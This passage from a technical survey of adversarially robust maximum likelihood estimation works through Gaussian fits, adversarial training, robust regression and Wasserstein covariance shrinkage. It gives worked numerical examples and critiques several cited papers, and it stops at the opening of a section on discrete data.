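The five points −2, −1, 0, 1 and 7 have mean 1 and median 0. For $\mu$ between 0 and 1, three points lie below it and two above, so the average absolute deviation rises at a rate of 1/5 as $\mu$ increases. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives $2(\mu-1)+2\varepsilon/5=0$, or $\mu=1-\varepsilon/5$. With $\varepsilon=1$ the robust mean is 0.8. The distances from 0.8 are 2.8, 1.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 6.2, and adding 1 to each and averaging the squares gives a variance of 15.76.

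For an average budget with $r=2$, let $s$ be the root mean square deviation of the data from $\mu$. By the triangle inequality, no movement within the budget can raise it above $s+\varepsilon$. The adversary reaches this limit by moving each point away from $\mu$ in proportion to its distance from $\mu$. The fitted variance is then $(s+\varepsilon)^2$, which is smallest when $\mu$ is the ordinary mean. For the five points, $s=\sqrt{10}$, so the robust fit has mean 1 and variance $(\sqrt{10}+1)^2=17.32$. The point at 7 moves by 1.90, and the point at 1 stays where it is. The inequality also holds when the adversary splits a point's weight, so this is the exact solution for the Wasserstein ball with $r=2$.

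| Fit | Mean | Variance | Clean NLL | Worst-case NLL, per-point budget | Worst-case NLL, average budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 10 | 2.570 | 2.860 | 2.936 |
| Robust, per-point budget | 0.8 | 15.76 | 2.616 | 2.798 | 2.849 |
| Robust, average budget | 1 | 17.32 | 2.634 | 2.801 | 2.845 |

Under the per-point adversary, the robust fit's NLL is 0.046 nats higher than the ordinary fit's on clean data and 0.062 nats lower in the worst case. Nearly all of the worst-case improvement comes from the larger variance, since a Gaussian that keeps the mean at 1 and uses the best variance for that mean, 15.8, has a worst-case NLL only 0.001 nats higher than the robust fit's. Choosing the wrong kind of budget makes little difference here too, since each robust fit is within 0.004 nats of the best possible score against the other adversary.

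Although the robust mean moves towards the median, a standard robust estimate of the centre, it gives little protection against outliers at a realistic budget. The point at 7 still pulls the centre to 0.8 and accounts for about two thirds of the variance. The robust mean reaches the median, 0, only when $\varepsilon=5$, and by then the variance is 58. If the 7 is a clerical error, the robust fit describes the other four points worse than the maximum likelihood fit does.

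### Refitting to attacked data

Adversarial training is an attempt to solve the min-max problem by alternating attacks and refits. On the five points with $\varepsilon=1$, it reaches the robust fit in one or two rounds. The ordinary fit has mean 1, so the attack can move the point at 1 either way. If that point moves up, the attacked points are −3, −2, −1, 2 and 8. Their mean of 0.8 and variance of 15.76 give the robust fit, and another round changes nothing. If the point moves down instead, the alternation needs one more round.

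Pope and colleagues analyse this procedure for a spherical Gaussian in $n$ dimensions with an unlimited supply of data. By symmetry, the attack leaves the mean where it is. When $\sigma=1$, one refit multiplies the variance by $1+\alpha$, where

$$\alpha=\frac{2\sqrt2\,\varepsilon}{n}\cdot\frac{\Gamma\big(\tfrac{n+1}{2}\big)}{\Gamma\big(\tfrac n2\big)}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n}$$

and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. In ten dimensions a standard normal point lies 3.084 from the centre on average, and its average squared distance is 10. Pushing every point out by 1 raises the average squared distance to $10+2\cdot3.084+1=17.17$. Divided over ten coordinates, this gives a variance of 1.717.

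That single refit already solves the min-max problem. The worst movement is straight away from the mean, whatever the variance, so a second attack on the original data sends every point to the same place as the first, and the refit gives a variance of 1.717 again. Pope and colleagues instead multiply the variance by $1+\alpha$ in every round, so that $m$ rounds give $\sigma^2(1+\alpha)^m$. This would be right if each round attacked new samples from the latest model and the budget grew in proportion to that model's standard deviation. Ten rounds by their formula raise the variance from 1 to about 222.5. With new samples from each model but a budget fixed at 1, ten rounds would raise it to only 16.8. Neither procedure matches their min-max objective for adversarial training, because that objective averages over the original data.

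The table shows how the extra rounds change the scores. The figures follow from the paper's formulas with $n=10$ and $\sigma=\varepsilon=1$, but do not appear in the paper. They omit the constant $5\ln2\pi$, which would be the same in every row.

| Rounds, by the formula | Variance | Clean NLL | Worst-case NLL | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.00 | 8.58 | 3.58 |
| 1 | 1.717 | 5.61 | 7.70 | 2.09 |
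| 2 | 2.948 | 7.10 | 8.32 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 222.5 | 27.05 | 27.06 | 0.016 |

The sensitivity falls in every round, but the worst-case NLL falls only in the first. After three rounds, the worst-case NLL is 9.80, higher than with no adversarial training. After ten rounds, the model scores far worse on unperturbed data than the original model does under attack.

The exact form of their robustness guarantee shows the same weakness. With probability above $1-\gamma$, no allowed perturbation lowers the log-likelihood of a random point by $\Delta$ or more once the number of rounds satisfies

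$$m\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\ln(1+\alpha)}\ln\!\left(\frac{2\sigma\varepsilon\,\max\{\sqrt{20\ln(1/\gamma)},\,\sqrt{2n}\}+\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2\Delta}\right).$$

In the same ten-dimensional example, this requires nine rounds to achieve a loss below 0.1 nats with 95% probability. The variance is then about 130 and the worst-case NLL is 24.4.

Pope and colleagues plot the drop in clean log-likelihood against the sensitivity for zero to ten rounds and describe the curve as a trade-off. Anyone who wants a low worst-case NLL can choose the point on the curve where the sum of the drop and the sensitivity is smallest, because that sum equals the worst-case NLL minus a constant. The sum is 3.58 for zero rounds, 2.70 for one and 22.06 for ten.

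One refit is enough for the spherical model because symmetry fixes the mean and the worst direction does not depend on the variance. When the variances along different axes can differ, the worst direction depends on their ratios, and estimating a full covariance matrix takes more work.

Alternating between attacking the points and refitting the model can fail even in one dimension if the mean is not fixed. With $\varepsilon=6$, the best mean for the five points is their median, 0. But if the alternation starts from a mean of 1, the mean eventually jumps back and forth between 7 and values below −2. When the mean is low, the attack moves most of the points up, and refitting raises the mean. The next attack then moves most of the points down.

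### One shift for every point

The same chase occurs in a simpler form when the adversary must add one vector $\delta$ to every data point, as a miscalibrated instrument does. Pope and colleagues call this a universal perturbation. When the model's mean matches that of the data, the deviations $x-\mu$ average to zero, so the cross term between them and the shift vanishes. The shift adds

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top K^{-1}\delta$$

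to the average NLL. This is the problem of the point at the mean again, so the worst shift has length $\varepsilon$ and lies along the direction of least variance.

Refitting to the shifted data moves the model's mean by $\delta$ and leaves the covariance unchanged. Applying the same shift again then does as much damage as before. Pope and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not defend against universal perturbations.

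Their conclusion holds for this alternating procedure but not for the min-max problem, which has a simple solution. In one dimension, let the data have mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For a model with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the worst shift takes the data farther from $\mu$, and the worst-case NLL is

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi v)+\frac{\sigma^2+(|m-\mu|+\varepsilon)^2}{2v}.$$

The best choice is $\mu=m$ and $v=\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2$. An analyst can obtain it by fitting an ordinary Gaussian to two pooled copies of the data, one shifted up by $\varepsilon$ and the other down by $\varepsilon$. Alternation fails because it fits only one copy at a time.

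With $\sigma=\varepsilon=1$ and the constant $\frac12\ln2\pi$ omitted, the ordinary fit has a worst-case NLL of 1. A model refitted to data shifted up by 1 has a worst-case NLL of 2.5 on the original data, because the adversary can shift the data down until their mean is two units from the model's. The min-max solution has variance 2 and a worst-case NLL of 0.847. Its sensitivity is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary fit.

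In several dimensions, the solution raises the smallest variances to a common level and leaves any larger ones unchanged. The increases add up to $\varepsilon^2$. If the variances are 4 and 1, $\varepsilon = 1$ gives 4 and 2, while $\varepsilon = 3$ gives 7 and 7.

A shared shift is the weakest adversary in Chao and Dobriban's ordering, and it gives the smallest fitted variance. For a large sample from a standard normal distribution and $\varepsilon=1$, the robust variance is 2 against a shared shift, 3.60 against a per-point budget and 4 against an average budget with $r=2$. An analyst who knows that an instrument's error is the same for every reading can therefore use a narrower Gaussian than one who knows only the size of the errors.

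### Searching for the robust fit

Larger problems have to be solved by computer. Fertis computed his robust estimate for the multivariate Gaussian with a first-order gradient method and compared it with the ordinary estimate on simulated data. Each step of such a method first finds the worst positions of the points under the current model, using the equation for $\eta$ if every point has its own Euclidean budget. It then computes the gradient of the NLL with the points fixed at those positions and adjusts the model slightly in the direction that lowers the NLL.

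Danskin's theorem, from the theory of max-min problems, justifies holding the points still even though their worst positions change with the model. It implies that if the worst positions are unique, the gradient of the worst-case NLL equals the ordinary gradient at those positions. If they are not unique, as when a point sits exactly at the mean, the worst-case NLL can have a kink. Small steps that shrink over time can still settle at a kink, whereas the full refits with $\varepsilon=6$ jumped back and forth across it.

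In *Robust Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Bertsimas and Nohadani developed a local and a global search and worked out the details for multivariate Gaussian data. A local search improves the current estimate step by step and can stop at a solution that is best only among its neighbours, while a global search also looks elsewhere. Bertsimas and Nohadani probably built on work they cite, including Danskin's 1966 article, methods for optimizing a quadratic function over a ball (the adversary's problem here), and their own earlier work on simulated annealing. Simulated annealing accepts some steps that make the solution worse, so that the search can leave a poor local optimum.

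A local search should be enough for the Gaussian. The NLL is a convex function of $K^{-1}$ and $K^{-1}\mu$ for any fixed data points. The worst-case NLL is a maximum of such functions, so it is also convex, and every local minimum is global. Global search is more useful for models such as mixtures of Gaussians, whose NLL can have many local minima even without an adversary.

Bertsimas and Nohadani tested their estimators against adversarial errors, which could take any value in a specified set, and probabilistic errors, which followed a distribution. The robust estimates kept their advantage in simulations with both types of error.

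It cannot hold for every kind of error. The earlier example of points pushed outwards is one exception, and independent noise is another. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 contaminates a very large sample from a standard normal distribution, maximum likelihood gives a standard deviation of 1.12, and the robust fit with a per-point budget of 0.5 gives 1.55. In small samples, the robust fit's larger estimate can help, since maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the variance.

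Their other test used past radiation therapy plans for cancer, which vary because patients' anatomies differ and planners work partly by trial and error. Bertsimas and Nohadani report that the robust estimators led to more reliable decisions on a large set of these plans. This evidence from real data concerns the quality of decisions rather than the accuracy of the fitted density.

### The same formula in linear regression

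Linear regression models a response $y$ as Gaussian with mean $\theta^\top x$ and variance $\sigma^2$, where $x$ is a vector of features, such as a patient's age and weight, and $\theta$ holds their coefficients. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, let the adversary move the features by a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon$ and leave the response alone. Such a movement changes the prediction by $\theta^\top\delta$, which lies between $-\varepsilon\|\theta\|$ and $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$. The adversary moves $x$ along $\theta$ in whichever direction takes the prediction farther from $y$, and the worst residual is

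$$|y-\theta^\top x|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|.$$

The worst-case NLL of a data set is the ordinary regression NLL with these larger residuals. They resemble $|x-\mu|+\varepsilon$ for the Gaussian on a line, except that the added amount now depends on the model. For the Gaussian, no choice of $\mu$ could reduce the added $\varepsilon$, so the robust fit could only become wider. In regression, smaller coefficients reduce the added amount by making the predictions less sensitive to the features, so the robust fit shrinks $\theta$ as well as raising $\sigma^2$.

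Least squares fits a line through the origin with slope 2 to the four points $(-1,-3)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,3)$, and every residual has size 1. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, each worst residual is $1+0.5\cdot2=2$, so the average squared worst residual is 4. The robust slope is 1.2. Two of the worst residuals are then 0.8 and the other two are 2.4, which lowers the average square to 3.2. The average squared residual on clean data rises from 1 to 1.64.

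This is the right trade for keeping predictions accurate when someone perturbs the features. It can be harmful when estimating the slope from features that already contain errors, because random errors in the features flatten a fitted line and the robust fit flattens it further. Suppose the true slope is 2, the clean feature and the noise in the response both have variance 1, and the recorded feature contains independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation 0.5. In a very large sample, least squares gives a slope of 1.6, and the robust fit with $\varepsilon=0.5$ gives about 1.07.

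Sabanayagam and colleagues extend the result to responses from other exponential families, which covers logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes and Poisson regression for counts. In the standard form of these models, the NLL is a convex function of $\theta^\top x$, so it is highest at one end of the interval the adversary can reach, and a program only has to check the two ends. Suppose a Poisson model predicts an average of 4 patients, 4 patients arrive, and the adversary can change the logarithm of the predicted average by 0.5 either way. Raising the prediction to 6.6 adds 0.59 nats, while lowering it to 2.4 adds 0.43, so the adversary raises it.

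The shape of the budget determines which coefficients shrink. If the adversary can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon$ separately, the added term becomes $\varepsilon\sum_j|\theta_j|$ instead of $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$. The lasso, a common regression method, penalizes this sum, which tends to set many coefficients exactly to zero. Fertis showed that the lasso follows from robust least squares with a suitable set of perturbations, and that the size and shape of the set determine the strength and type of the penalty. He also built robust versions of logistic regression for errors in the features, in the response and in both. All of them are convex problems, and they had a higher success rate than ordinary logistic regression on held-out data, both simulated and real.

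## Estimating a covariance matrix against worst-case perturbations

The covariance matrix is the hard part of fitting a Gaussian with many variables. For 100 variables it has 5,050 distinct entries, and most uses of the model need its inverse, the precision matrix. The precision matrix appears in the Gaussian log-density and determines which mix of investments has the lowest variance. For Gaussian variables, its entry for a pair is zero exactly when the two are independent given all the others.

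### Why the ordinary estimate fails

Maximum likelihood estimates the precision matrix by inverting the sample covariance $S$. This fails when there are at least as many variables as data points, because $S$ then has an eigenvalue of zero and no inverse.

$S$ can be inaccurate even when there are enough data points to make it invertible. Its largest eigenvalue is the variance in the direction in which the sample varies most, so it tends to be too large, and its smallest tends to be too small for the same reason. With 100 independent variables of variance 1 and 400 data points, random matrix theory predicts sample eigenvalues from about 0.25 to 2.25, although every true eigenvalue is 1. Inverting $S$ turns the eigenvalue of 0.25 into a precision of 4, when the true precision is 1.

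Stein's loss is a common measure of such errors. For a true covariance $\Sigma$ and an estimated precision matrix $X$ of $p$ variables, it is

$$L(X)=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma X)-\log\det(\Sigma X)-p.$$

This loss is twice the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and fitted Gaussians when their means agree, and therefore twice the increase in clean NLL caused by the wrong covariance. It penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. Estimating a variance at a quarter of its true value adds 1.61 to the loss, while estimating it at four times its true value adds 0.64.

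### The Wasserstein shrinkage estimator

Nguyen, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Inverse Covariance Estimation*, start from the Gaussian with the sample mean and covariance, and let an adversary replace it with any Gaussian $Q$ within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$, with $r=2$. Their estimator solves

$$\min_{\mu,\,X\succ0}\Big\{-\log\det X+\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(x-\mu)^\top X(x-\mu)\big]\Big\},$$

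where $X\succ0$ means that all eigenvalues of $X$ are positive. Apart from a constant, this is twice the worst-case NLL. A limit on the KL divergence would not work here, because a Gaussian with a singular covariance is infinitely far from every Gaussian with an invertible one.

Restricting the adversary to Gaussians does not weaken it, because the expectation depends only on the mean and covariance of $Q$. An adversary with an average budget of the same size can produce the same worst covariance by stretching the data and by splitting points in any direction where the data have no spread.

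The abstract describes the objective as the worst case of Stein's loss, which is not quite right. Stein's loss also contains $-\log\det\Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ is now the covariance of $Q$. Nguyen and colleagues drop this term as a constant, but it changes with the adversary's choice of $Q$. For one variable with a sample variance of 1 and a budget of 0.5, the adversary can choose any standard deviation from 0.5 to 1.5. Minimizing the worst-case NLL then gives a variance of 2.25. Minimizing the worst case of Stein's loss would give 0.91, because it also accounts for the possibility that the true variance is small. The estimator's guarantee therefore covers the NLL on perturbed data but not the accuracy of the covariance.

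Nguyen and colleagues prove that the sample mean remains the best centre and that the best $X$ has the same eigenvectors as $S$. The problem then splits into one small problem per eigenvector, linked only by the shared budget. Let $v_i$ be the sample variance along eigenvector $i$, let $x_i$ be the model's precision there, and let $t_i$ be the standard deviation that the adversary chooses. The adversary maximizes $\sum_i x_it_i^2$ subject to

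$$\sum_i\big(t_i-\sqrt{v_i}\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2.$$

With a Lagrange multiplier $\gamma$ as the price of squared movement, the adversary's best choice satisfies $x_it_i=\gamma(t_i-\sqrt{v_i})$. The analyst's best answer to data with variance $t_i^2$ is the ordinary estimate, $x_i=1/t_i^2$. Putting the two together gives

$$t_i-\sqrt{v_i}=\frac{1}{\gamma t_i}.$$

The standard deviation rises most where its final value is smallest, so the narrow directions take most of the movement. Solving this quadratic equation for $t_i$ and squaring gives the robust variance,

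$$t_i^2=\frac1\gamma+\frac{v_i}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{v_i^2}{4}+\frac{v_i}{\gamma}}.$$

The budget fixes $\gamma$ through $\gamma^2\varepsilon^2=\sum_i1/t_i^2$, which a computer solves by bisection. With a single variable, the variance is $(\sqrt v+\varepsilon)^2$, as before. The paper prints the formula for the precision instead,

$$x_i=\gamma\Big[1-\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{v_i^2\gamma^2+4v_i\gamma}-v_i\gamma\Big)\Big],$$

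and this is correctly the reciprocal of the robust variance.

The closed form no longer applies when the analyst already knows that some entries of the precision matrix are zero. In that case the starting point is a convex problem that Nguyen and colleagues derive for any set of allowed matrices defined by such zeros:

$$\min_{X,\gamma}\ -\log\det X+\gamma\big(\varepsilon^2-\mathrm{tr}\,S\big)+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big[(\gamma I-X)^{-1}S\big],$$

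with $\gamma$ larger than every eigenvalue of $X$. If $\gamma$ were below one of them, the adversary's gain from moving data in that direction would outgrow the price, and the penalized problem would have no maximum. General-purpose software can solve this problem only for a modest number of variables. Nguyen and colleagues built a Newton-type method for it, which by their account handles up to about 10,000 variables on a standard PC.

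### What happens to the eigenvalues

The table follows two directions with sample variances 4 and 0.25, for $\gamma=1$. This corresponds to a budget of 0.884.

| | Wide direction | Narrow direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sample variance | 4 | 0.25 |
| Robust variance | 5.83 | 1.64 |
| Increase in standard deviation | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Share of the squared budget | 22% | 78% |

The ratio between the variances falls from 16 to 3.6. As the budget grows, the ratio keeps falling towards 1, so the fitted Gaussian becomes closer to spherical. A direction with no spread gets variance $1/\gamma$, so the estimate is invertible for every positive budget, however few data points there are.

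The estimator keeps the sample eigenvalues in the same order. Stein's shrinkage method can reverse this order, and then needs a separate correction. Rotating the data rotates the estimate in the same way. The estimator also leaves the sample eigenvectors unchanged, so it does not correct any tilt caused by sampling error.

"Shrinkage" here refers to the precision matrix, so every variance goes up, including the largest ones, which already tend to be too high. Suppose both true variances are 1 and the sample gives 0.25 and 2.25. With $\gamma=4$ the robust estimates are 0.65 and 2.73. The second estimate is now further from the truth, but Stein's loss drops from 1.87 to 0.47 because correcting the severe underestimate of the first variance matters more. Linear shrinkage, which averages $S$ with a simpler matrix, can move both variances towards their true values. An equal mix of $S$ and the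 identity matrix scaled to the average variance of 1.25 gives 0.75 and 1.75, with a loss of 0.18. The example favours linear shrinkage because the true covariance is itself a multiple of the identity.

### Experiments with unperturbed data

Nguyen and colleagues compared their Wasserstein estimator with linear shrinkage and with $\ell_1$-penalized maximum likelihood, which adds a multiple of $\sum_{i,j}|X_{ij}|$ to the objective and so sets many entries of the precision matrix to zero. They simulated 20 variables with 10 to 60 data points, running 100 trials per setting, and the Wasserstein estimator had the lowest Stein's loss throughout. Its lead over linear shrinkage was clearer than its lead over the $\ell_1$ method, and was larger in small samples.

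Two features of the design limit this result. In each trial, every method used the setting that minimized its loss against the true covariance, which an analyst would not know. The linear method averaged $S$ with the diagonal matrix of sample variances, but Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a scaled identity matrix is more common.

The tests on real data used the estimates to classify tissue samples from the activity of between 20 and 100 genes. The settings had to be chosen without knowing the true covariance matrix. On the colon cancer data, the Wasserstein and $\ell_1$ methods never differed by more than one of the 33 test samples. On the leukaemia data with 80 or 100 genes, the Wasserstein method classified 31 of 34 samples correctly and the $\ell_1$ method 28.

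In a test on investment portfolios chosen to minimize the variance of monthly returns, the $\ell_1$ method gave the lowest variance on both data sets. On the larger set, its standard deviation was 3.42, compared with 3.52 for the Wasserstein estimator. The Wasserstein portfolios had the highest average return and ratio of return to risk, although the portfolios were not chosen to maximize either.

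The last test used sunshine data from 400 map squares of the Swiss Alps. Each estimate used one year of daily data, so there were fewer days than variables. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that distant squares are independent given the rest and fixed the corresponding entries at zero. With these zeros, the Wasserstein estimator had an average Stein's loss 13.5% below that of the $\ell_1$ method and took 52 seconds instead of 1,494. Part of the advantage may come from the zeros, since the $\ell_1$ method did not have that information.

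These experiments show that the estimator is a good regularizer for small samples, but they do not measure protection against an adversary because none of them perturbed the data.

### The robust covariance of two Gaussian classes

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) arrive at the same covariance in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, while studying why tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. They argue that images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. To study this exactly, they fit two Gaussian classes, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$, by robust maximum likelihood with unlimited data.

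Their main text gives each point its own budget, a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon$. Their proof uses a different adversary. It moves each point $x$ by $M(x-\mu)$, where $M$ is one diagonal matrix for all points, and the expected squared length of the movement must equal $\varepsilon^2$. This is an average budget with $r=2$, limited to stretching the data along fixed axes. The Wasserstein adversary does exactly this anyway, so the limitation makes no difference. The resulting covariance is

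$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}.$$

It maps an eigenvalue $v$ to the same value as the Wasserstein formula does, with $\lambda$ in place of $\gamma$. Ilyas and colleagues prove it only for budgets below some threshold, but the proof by Nguyen and colleagues covers every positive budget.

The printed formula is correct, but the equation that links $\lambda$ to the budget $\varepsilon$ sets the expected squared movement equal to $\varepsilon$ when it should be $\varepsilon^2$. For variances 4 and 0.25 with $\lambda=1$, the expected squared movement is 0.781, so the budget is 0.884, whereas the printed equation would make it 0.781. As the budget shrinks, $\lambda$ grows like $1/\varepsilon$, but the paper's bounds on $\lambda$ carry over the error and give $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$.

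Ilyas and colleagues justify the change of budget by arguing that in high dimensions nearly all the movements have the same length, so the average and per-point budgets agree. This argument holds when many directions contribute comparable amounts to the movement. If most of the budget goes to one very narrow direction, the length still varies from point to point, however many wide directions there are.

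The classifier weights each direction by the inverse of its variance, so it relies less on the narrow direction when it uses the robust fit. Let the class mean be 1 in both directions, again with variances 4 and 0.25. The ordinary classifier gives the narrow direction 16 times the weight of the wide one, and the robust classifier gives it 3.6 times the weight. Switching to the robust classifier raises the error rate on clean data from 2.0% to 4.4%, but lowers it from 37% to 31% when an attacker can move each point by up to 0.884. The narrow direction is more useful for classifying clean points but easier to attack, which is the conflict that Ilyas and colleagues see in images. They also prove that, for a given total variance, the ordinary fit is least vulnerable when all directions have equal variance, though their attacker faces a penalty on movement instead of a cap.

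### When every point has its own Euclidean budget

Xie (2026), in *Adversarially Perturbed Precision Matrix Estimation*, works with a per-point budget and a mean fixed at zero. With Euclidean length, Xie claims that this problem is equivalent to the Wasserstein one of Nguyen and colleagues. Two data points are enough to disprove the claim. Let the points be 0 and 2, and let the budget be 0.5. The per-point adversary moves them to 0.5 and 2.5, and the average square is

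$$\tfrac12\big(0.5^2+2.5^2\big)=3.25.$$

The Wasserstein adversary raises the root mean square from $\sqrt2$ to $\sqrt2+0.5$, so the fitted variance is $(\sqrt2+0.5)^2\approx3.66$. The two estimators therefore give different variances.

The mistake is in the appendix, where Xie first writes the worst case for a single point as a minimum over a multiplier. The best multiplier depends on the point, but the next step averages over the data with a single multiplier for all points. In the example, the best multiplier is five times the model's precision for the point at 2 and equal to the precision for the point at 0. The shared multiplier is 3.83 times the precision, which corresponds to an adversary that moves the point at 2 by 0.71 and leaves the other where it is. The root mean square movement is still 0.5, but the point at 2 has exceeded its cap.

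Much of the result holds after a small correction. The minimum over one shared multiplier is never lower than the average of the separate minima, so Xie's convex problem gives an upper bound on the per-point objective. The algebra equating this problem with the Wasserstein one is correct. The Wasserstein shrinkage estimator therefore minimizes an upper bound on the per-point worst-case NLL, and Xie's semidefinite program computes that estimator.

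The two problems agree exactly when the multiplier is the same for all points, as with points at −1 and 1. They can also be close in high dimensions. For a spherical Gaussian with variance 1 and a budget of 1, the per-point and Wasserstein fits have variances of 3.60 and 4 in one dimension, but 1.717 and 1.732 in ten.

### When every coordinate has its own budget

Xie also studies an adversary that may change each coordinate of a point by up to $\varepsilon$, which bounds the change in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The worst position is then a corner of a box, and a box in 30 dimensions has over a billion corners. Finding the worst corner for a general precision matrix is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

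Xie therefore replaces the worst case with an upper bound. Expanding the quadratic form gives

$$(x+\delta)^\top X(x+\delta)=x^\top Xx+2x^\top X\delta+\delta^\top X\delta.$$

Replacing every term that contains $\delta$ with its largest possible absolute value, and then averaging over the data, leads to the objective

$$-\log\det X+\mathrm{tr}(SX)+2\varepsilon\sum_{j,k}\omega_k|X_{kj}|+\varepsilon^2\sum_{j,k}|X_{kj}|,$$

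where $\omega_k$ is the average absolute value of variable $k$ and $S$ is the matrix of second moments around zero. This is an $\ell_1$ penalty with weights that depend on the scale of the variables.

The bound is exact when $X$ is diagonal, but it can be very loose for correlated variables. For a single point at (1, 1), a precision matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −0.9 off it, and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the true worst-case value of the quadratic form is 1.15, while the bound is 4.95. The bound is larger because its absolute values prevent negative terms from cancelling positive ones.

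The looseness of the bound also helps, because it lets the penalty set entries of the precision matrix exactly to zero. These zeros come from the bound rather than from robustness itself. In large samples, the solution of the exact $\ell_\infty$ problem is approximately normal, so it has no tendency to land exactly on zero, whereas Xie shows that the solution of the bounded problem does.

Xie proves that a budget proportional to $\sqrt{\log d/n}$ works for recovering which entries are zero, where $d$ is the number of variables and $n$ the number of data points. With high probability, the estimate has no false connections and every entry is within a constant times $\sqrt{\log d/n}$ of its true value. If the true connections are strong enough relative to this error, the method finds all of them with the correct sign. Squaring the number of variables only doubles $\log d$, so doubling the data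 keeps the rate the same. The theorem leaves the diagonal unpenalized for simplicity.

The theorem, like the ordinary $\ell_1$ method, needs an incoherence condition, which limits how strongly the absent connections can depend on the real ones. When the variables have very different scales, Xie's upper bound on incoherence is lower than the $\ell_1$ method's by a factor of roughly the ratio of the largest standard deviation to the smallest. Xie calls the new condition a possible relaxation, because comparing two upper bounds does not prove that it is always easier to satisfy. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation is a simpler way to deal with unequal scales, so the $\ell_1$ method on standardized data is the more informative comparison.

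Xie ran it in simulations with 30 variables, five of which had ten times their original scale. Xie set the budgets and penalties using an automatic criterion that weighs fit against complexity. In the chain models, each variable connects to neighbours up to two, three or four steps away. The table gives results for 40 data points, averaged over 100 runs. The first number is the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. The percentage is the share of true connections the method found.

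| Model | Perturbed | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_1$, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, two steps | 0.263 (11.5%) | 0.010 (23.2%) | 0.148 (9.6%) |
| Chain, three steps | 0.223 (7.2%) | −0.035 (17.3%) | 0.085 (4.5%) |
| Chain, four steps | 0.195 (5.3%) | −0.059 (15.4%) | 0.031 (1.1%) |
| Star | 0.611 (99.7%) | 0.546 (99.9%) | 0.236 (85.4%) |
| Circle | 0.363 (100%) | 0.294 (100%) | 0.346 (100%) |

The perturbed method has the highest correlation in every row, but in the chains it misses about nine in ten connections. Its 88% accuracy in the two-step chain is barely above the 87% that a method reporting no connections would score. In the circle model, the standardized $\ell_1$ method did better with 20 and with 30 data points.

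As described, the star matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.2 between the centre and each of the other 29 variables. Its smallest eigenvalue is $1-0.2\sqrt{29}\approx-0.08$, so it cannot be a precision matrix, and Xie must have produced the star results with a slightly different matrix.

On real leukaemia data from 72 patients, using 20 to 60 genes, the perturbed method classified between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points more patients correctly than the $\ell_1$ method. A small difference is expected because Xie first standardized the data, which removed most of the variation in scale that the weights exploit. The test data were unperturbed, as in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, so the results reflect how well the penalty works as a regularizer.

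### The budget as a tuning parameter

In these experiments the analyst tunes $\varepsilon$ like the strength of any other penalty. It should shrink as data accumulate, at a rate that depends on the goal.

The radius can be chosen so that the Wasserstein ball contains the true Gaussian with a given confidence. Nguyen and colleagues show that a radius proportional to $n^{-1/2}$ achieves this in large samples. The much slower rate of $n^{-1/d}$ applies when the true distribution can have any shape.

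A ball large enough to contain the true distribution can be too large for accurate estimation. In simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, the radius with the lowest Stein's loss shrank roughly as $n^{-0.61}$ to $n^{-0.68}$. These rates come from samples of at most 60 data points for 20 variables and may differ in large samples. For a single variable with a known mean, the best multiple of the sample variance under Stein's loss is $n/(n-2)$, which corresponds to a radius of about $1/n$ standard deviations.

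Xie analyzes the per-point estimator when the budget is proportional to $n^{-a}$. If $a$ is below ½, the bias from the perturbations eventually outweighs the sampling error. At $a=½$, the two are of the same order. If $a$ is above ½, the bias becomes negligible and the estimator has the same limiting distribution as ordinary maximum likelihood. The table illustrates this with 10,000 data points for one variable whose true variance and precision are both 1.

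| Budget | Value | Bias of the precision | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n^{-1/4}$ | 0.1 | −0.145 | 0.014 |
| $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.01 | −0.016 | 0.014 |
| $n^{-3/4}$ | 0.001 | −0.0016 | 0.014 |

Xie derives these limits directly from the per-point problem, so they do not depend on the mistaken equivalence. For the same reason, the exact size of the bias does not apply to the Wasserstein estimator, whose bias is about 25% larger with one variable and a small budget.

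The budget for recovering zeros, $\sqrt{\log d/n}$, shrinks at the $a=½$ rate when the number of variables $d$ is fixed. An analyst who wants exact zeros from this method must therefore accept some bias in the remaining entries.

When the budget represents a real attacker or a faulty instrument, the bias never goes away. At a fixed budget of 0.884, the robust variances in the earlier example settle at 5.83 and 1.64 even with unlimited clean data, while the true variances are 4 and 0.25. Tuning $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation on clean data would drive the budget towards zero, removing both the bias and the protection.

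## Fitting discrete data and probabilistic circuits

Survey answers, purchase records and web visits often come as strings of bits, one for each yes-or-no question. The budget for such data limits the number of flipped bits, so the distance between two records is the Hamming distance, the number of positions where they differ.

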